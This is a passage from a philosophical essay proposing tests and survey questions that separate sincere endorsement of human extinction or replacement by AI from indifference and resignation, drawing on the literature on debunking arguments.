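We can tell a considered position from fatalism by asking people whether they would still accept human extinction or replacement by AI if it were easy to prevent. A resigned person would not. We could also offer a small reward for preventing it, to separate indifference from endorsement. An indifferent person would prevent extinction for ten dollars, but someone who thought it would be a great good would turn the money down. We must explain how prevention would work. Otherwise, someone might refuse to prevent a voluntary extinction only because he imagines forcing people to have children.

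One test of a considered position is whether the person can name their premises and say what would change their mind. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. He believes Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it, so he should be less sure if he finds he has misremembered the name. Similarly, a successionist who relies on the happiness of future AIs should change his mind if he learns that they can't feel anything. If he keeps the conclusion and looks for a new premise, he probably didn't reach it through the old one. Demanding much fluency would be unfair, however, because many people who want humanity to survive would also struggle to say why.

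One test is to ask which successor, or which manner of extinction, the person accepts. The arguments for a happy civilisation of AIs often conflict with those for an empty planet, so someone who accepts "the end of humanity" without asking what comes next is unlikely to have been persuaded by any of them.

One test is whether people who accept human extinction or replacement by AI apply that view to themselves and their families. Anyone who makes an exception for their own daughter is judging a different outcome from the one they say they accept. People can pass this test without being calm about the outcome. A judge may think a prison sentence is fair and still weep when her son receives it, but she would be inconsistent if she thought that only her son should go free.

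The final sign is whether their actions fit the view. Giving up a career or a plan to have children because of it is stronger evidence of sincere belief than just saying that humans have had their turn. But people often fail to live by what they sincerely believe. For example, a doctor who smokes may still believe that smoking kills.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Kulveit suggests that some people become successionists because the idea makes their jobs easier to bear. An engineer who started that way might still pass all five tests. Whether that motive counts against his belief depends on what supports the belief now.

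McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, describes how the chemist August Kekulé came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring after dreaming of a snake devouring its own tail. Kekulé later confirmed the idea by experiment, so it would be silly to reject it because of the dream. Logic textbooks call this mistake the genetic fallacy. McBrayer thinks the name is misleading, because a belief's origin sometimes does matter. He borrows an example in which you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You should then doubt that belief until you check a history book, even though it is true.

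Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out what a sound debunking explanation needs.

1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A debunking explanation has to show that the process behind a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Finding an irrelevant influence in the belief's history isn't enough. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Even a successful debunking explanation shows only that a person has no good reason for the belief, which may still be true.

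Kahane allows that someone can adopt a belief for a bad reason and later find good ones. If the engineer later read Shiller's argument for replacement and now relies on it, he may be like Kekulé after the experiments. But if his need for comfort also stops him from noticing the argument's flaws, he is still rationalising. Outsiders can rarely tell which is happening, but they can read Shiller and look for flaws themselves.

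McBrayer compares the possibilities to a car's fuel gauge. If the wire to the tank is cut, a reading of "full" is no evidence of how much fuel is left. If the factory installed the float wrongly, so that the gauge shows "full" when the tank is empty, the same reading is evidence that the tank is empty. Comfort is at most like the cut wire, in that a belief people hold because it comforts them is no evidence either way. Critics of successionism sometimes treat comfort like the reversed gauge, as though a comforting view were probably false.

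Kulveit's account doesn't yet give good reason to discount successionists' beliefs. A wish to feel like a hero is a poor guide to the value of digital minds, but there is little evidence that this wish makes people successionists.

Debunking is most useful when we have only someone's word to go on. Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that we often reject what people tell us by attributing a bias to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of AI developers would call superintelligence unstoppable if it really were, and that 60% would also say so if a treaty could stop it, because the belief is convenient. A developer's saying so would then give us no evidence either way. If only 20% would say so when a treaty could stop it, the remark would be three times as likely if superintelligence really were unstoppable, so the bias would weaken the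 testimony without making it worthless.

### The origins of the wish to survive

The wish for humanity to survive must meet the same standard. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that were drawn to danger or saw no reason to protect their young would have left few descendants. We would therefore expect people to value survival and children whether or not these have value independent of our attitudes.

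This explanation fits love of one's own children better than concern for humanity. There is no obvious reason why natural selection would have favored caring about strangers in the year 3000. Street calls the evolutionary story speculative and allows that culture and rational reflection have also shaped our values. But people may care about humanity partly because they extend their love for their families to it, and that love might have arisen regardless of humanity's value.

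A successionist who argues that evolution discredits his opponents' wish to survive faces a problem Kahane raises, which is that the same argument may discredit other values too. Evolution can explain why we enjoy pleasure and hate pain at least as easily as it explains why we want to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to survive, it also discredits the successionist's belief that blissful AIs would be valuable and the antinatalist's belief that suffering is bad.

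Kahane adds that evolutionary debunking arguments threaten only people who think values exist independently of what anyone cares about. A successionist who says that the universe would be objectively better without us is claiming that such values exist, so the arguments threaten his view more than that of a woman who says that humanity matters to her and to other humans. He could reply that he, too, is only describing what he cares about, but then he can hardly accuse her of bias.

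Benatar offers his own debunking explanation in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which argues that the intuitions opposed to his conclusions are unreliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, his evidence that people overrate their lives is that they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adjust their expectations after a misfortune, and judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with others.

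If people would call their lives good however bad they were, their saying so would be poor evidence that their lives are good. But a tendency to overrate life doesn't show that life is bad, just as a fuel gauge that reads slightly high doesn't show that the tank is empty. Some of the evidence for this tendency may not show a mistake. For example, a woman who loses the use of her legs but enjoys her days again two years later may be right to call her life good.

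### Four cases

A survey respondent who says that human extinction would be "neither good nor bad" hasn't told us enough to apply any of the tests. She may be indifferent, undecided or even a metaphysical nihilist who would still prevent extinction. Asking whether she would prevent it if that were easy would rule out some of these possibilities. Asking for her premises might only make her invent some. If she has none, she has no considered position, but that doesn't make her a fatalist.

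An antinatalist persuaded by Benatar does much better. He can state his premises, and he knows that a better explanation of Benatar's four judgements about having children would weaken those premises. (Benatar wrote in 2012 that none of the criticisms he was answering had caused him to revise his views, which could mean that he was stubborn or that the criticisms were weak.) He also specifies that he accepts extinction only if it comes about because people voluntarily stop having children.

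An antinatalist can apply his view to himself without wanting to die. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benatar thinks no life is worth starting but many are worth continuing, although some critics reject the distinction. If the antinatalist already has a daughter, he can love her and regret having created her, but planning a second child would be hard to reconcile with his view. He is probably not a fatalist about extinction, and if he doubts that people will ever stop having children, he is resigned to humanity's survival instead.

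The question about easy prevention is harder for him if the threat is an asteroid. The impact would kill billions of people who want to go on living, but stopping it would allow many more births, each of which he considers a harm. Antinatalists could disagree about what to do, and neither answer would show a lack of thought.

The successionist in the third case would accept replacement only if the AIs were conscious and happy and nobody used force. He has said which successor he means and what would change his mind, and he would prevent any replacement that broke his conditions. His actions are the most informative test of whether he takes those conditions seriously. If he does, he should want a way to check them before handing anything over, and a way to stop if the AIs fail. If he hurries to build the successor before anyone can tell whether it feels anything, he is acting as though he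 had no conditions.

The tests are inconclusive when nobody can check the conditions. Someone who says the successor must be "worthy", without saying by what standard, might reject every AI or accept any of them. Such vagueness isn't always evasive, because there is no agreed test for consciousness, and even a careful successionist may be unable to say exactly what evidence would satisfy him.

A developer who says that AI will come anyway may be right that he can't stop it alone, but wrong that everyone together couldn't. If he quits, his company can hire somebody else, and superintelligence may arrive just as soon. But it can't arrive if nobody builds it. We should therefore ask whether he would press a button that peacefully stopped every company at once. If he would, he is resigned to AI, and he should welcome a workable treaty that did the same thing. If he wouldn't, inevitability isn't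 his real reason for carrying on. He may have a better one, such as the hope of curing diseases.

We can't infer much from the developer's decision to stay in his job, because he may want the salary, enjoy working with his colleagues or believe that he makes the product safer. A skilled rationaliser could also pass the tests by giving excellent premises, refusing to press the button and calmly including his own children among those replaced. We could show him strong evidence that a treaty would work. If he then found replacement less acceptable, his acceptance probably depended on thinking that nobody could prevent it. If his view didn't change, we would have to judge his arguments on their merits.

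### Questions for a survey

A survey could distinguish endorsement, indifference and resignation by asking four questions about one clearly described outcome. It could ask people to imagine, for example, that humans choose to have fewer and fewer children over the next 200 years, until no humans are left and AI systems carry on in their place.

1. Would this be good, bad or neither, or are you not sure?
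2. Suppose people could easily prevent it without harming or forcing anyone. Should they prevent it, should they let it happen, does it not matter, or are you not sure?
3. In reality, could governments, companies and citizens together make it less likely: yes, no or not sure?
4. Would your first answer change if the AIs had no feelings? Would it change if they killed people to take over?

| Attitude | Good or bad? | Prevent it if easy? | Could people make it less likely? |
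|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Good | Let it happen | Any answer |
| Indifference | Neither | Doesn't matter | Any answer |
| Resignation | Bad | Prevent it | No |
| Opposition with hope | Bad | Prevent it | Yes |

The fourth question shows whether people distinguish between successors and between ways of replacing humanity. Researchers should ask half the participants the third question first. People may come to like an outcome they have just called unstoppable, and comparing the two halves would show whether they do.

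Using two answers to identify endorsement would also reduce the number of careless respondents miscounted as welcoming the end of humanity. The first two questions above have four answers each, so only one in 16 people answering at random would choose both "good" and "let it happen". With a single question that has three answers, one in three would choose "good". A second question would not screen out people who answer as a joke, because they can easily pick the most outrageous answer twice.
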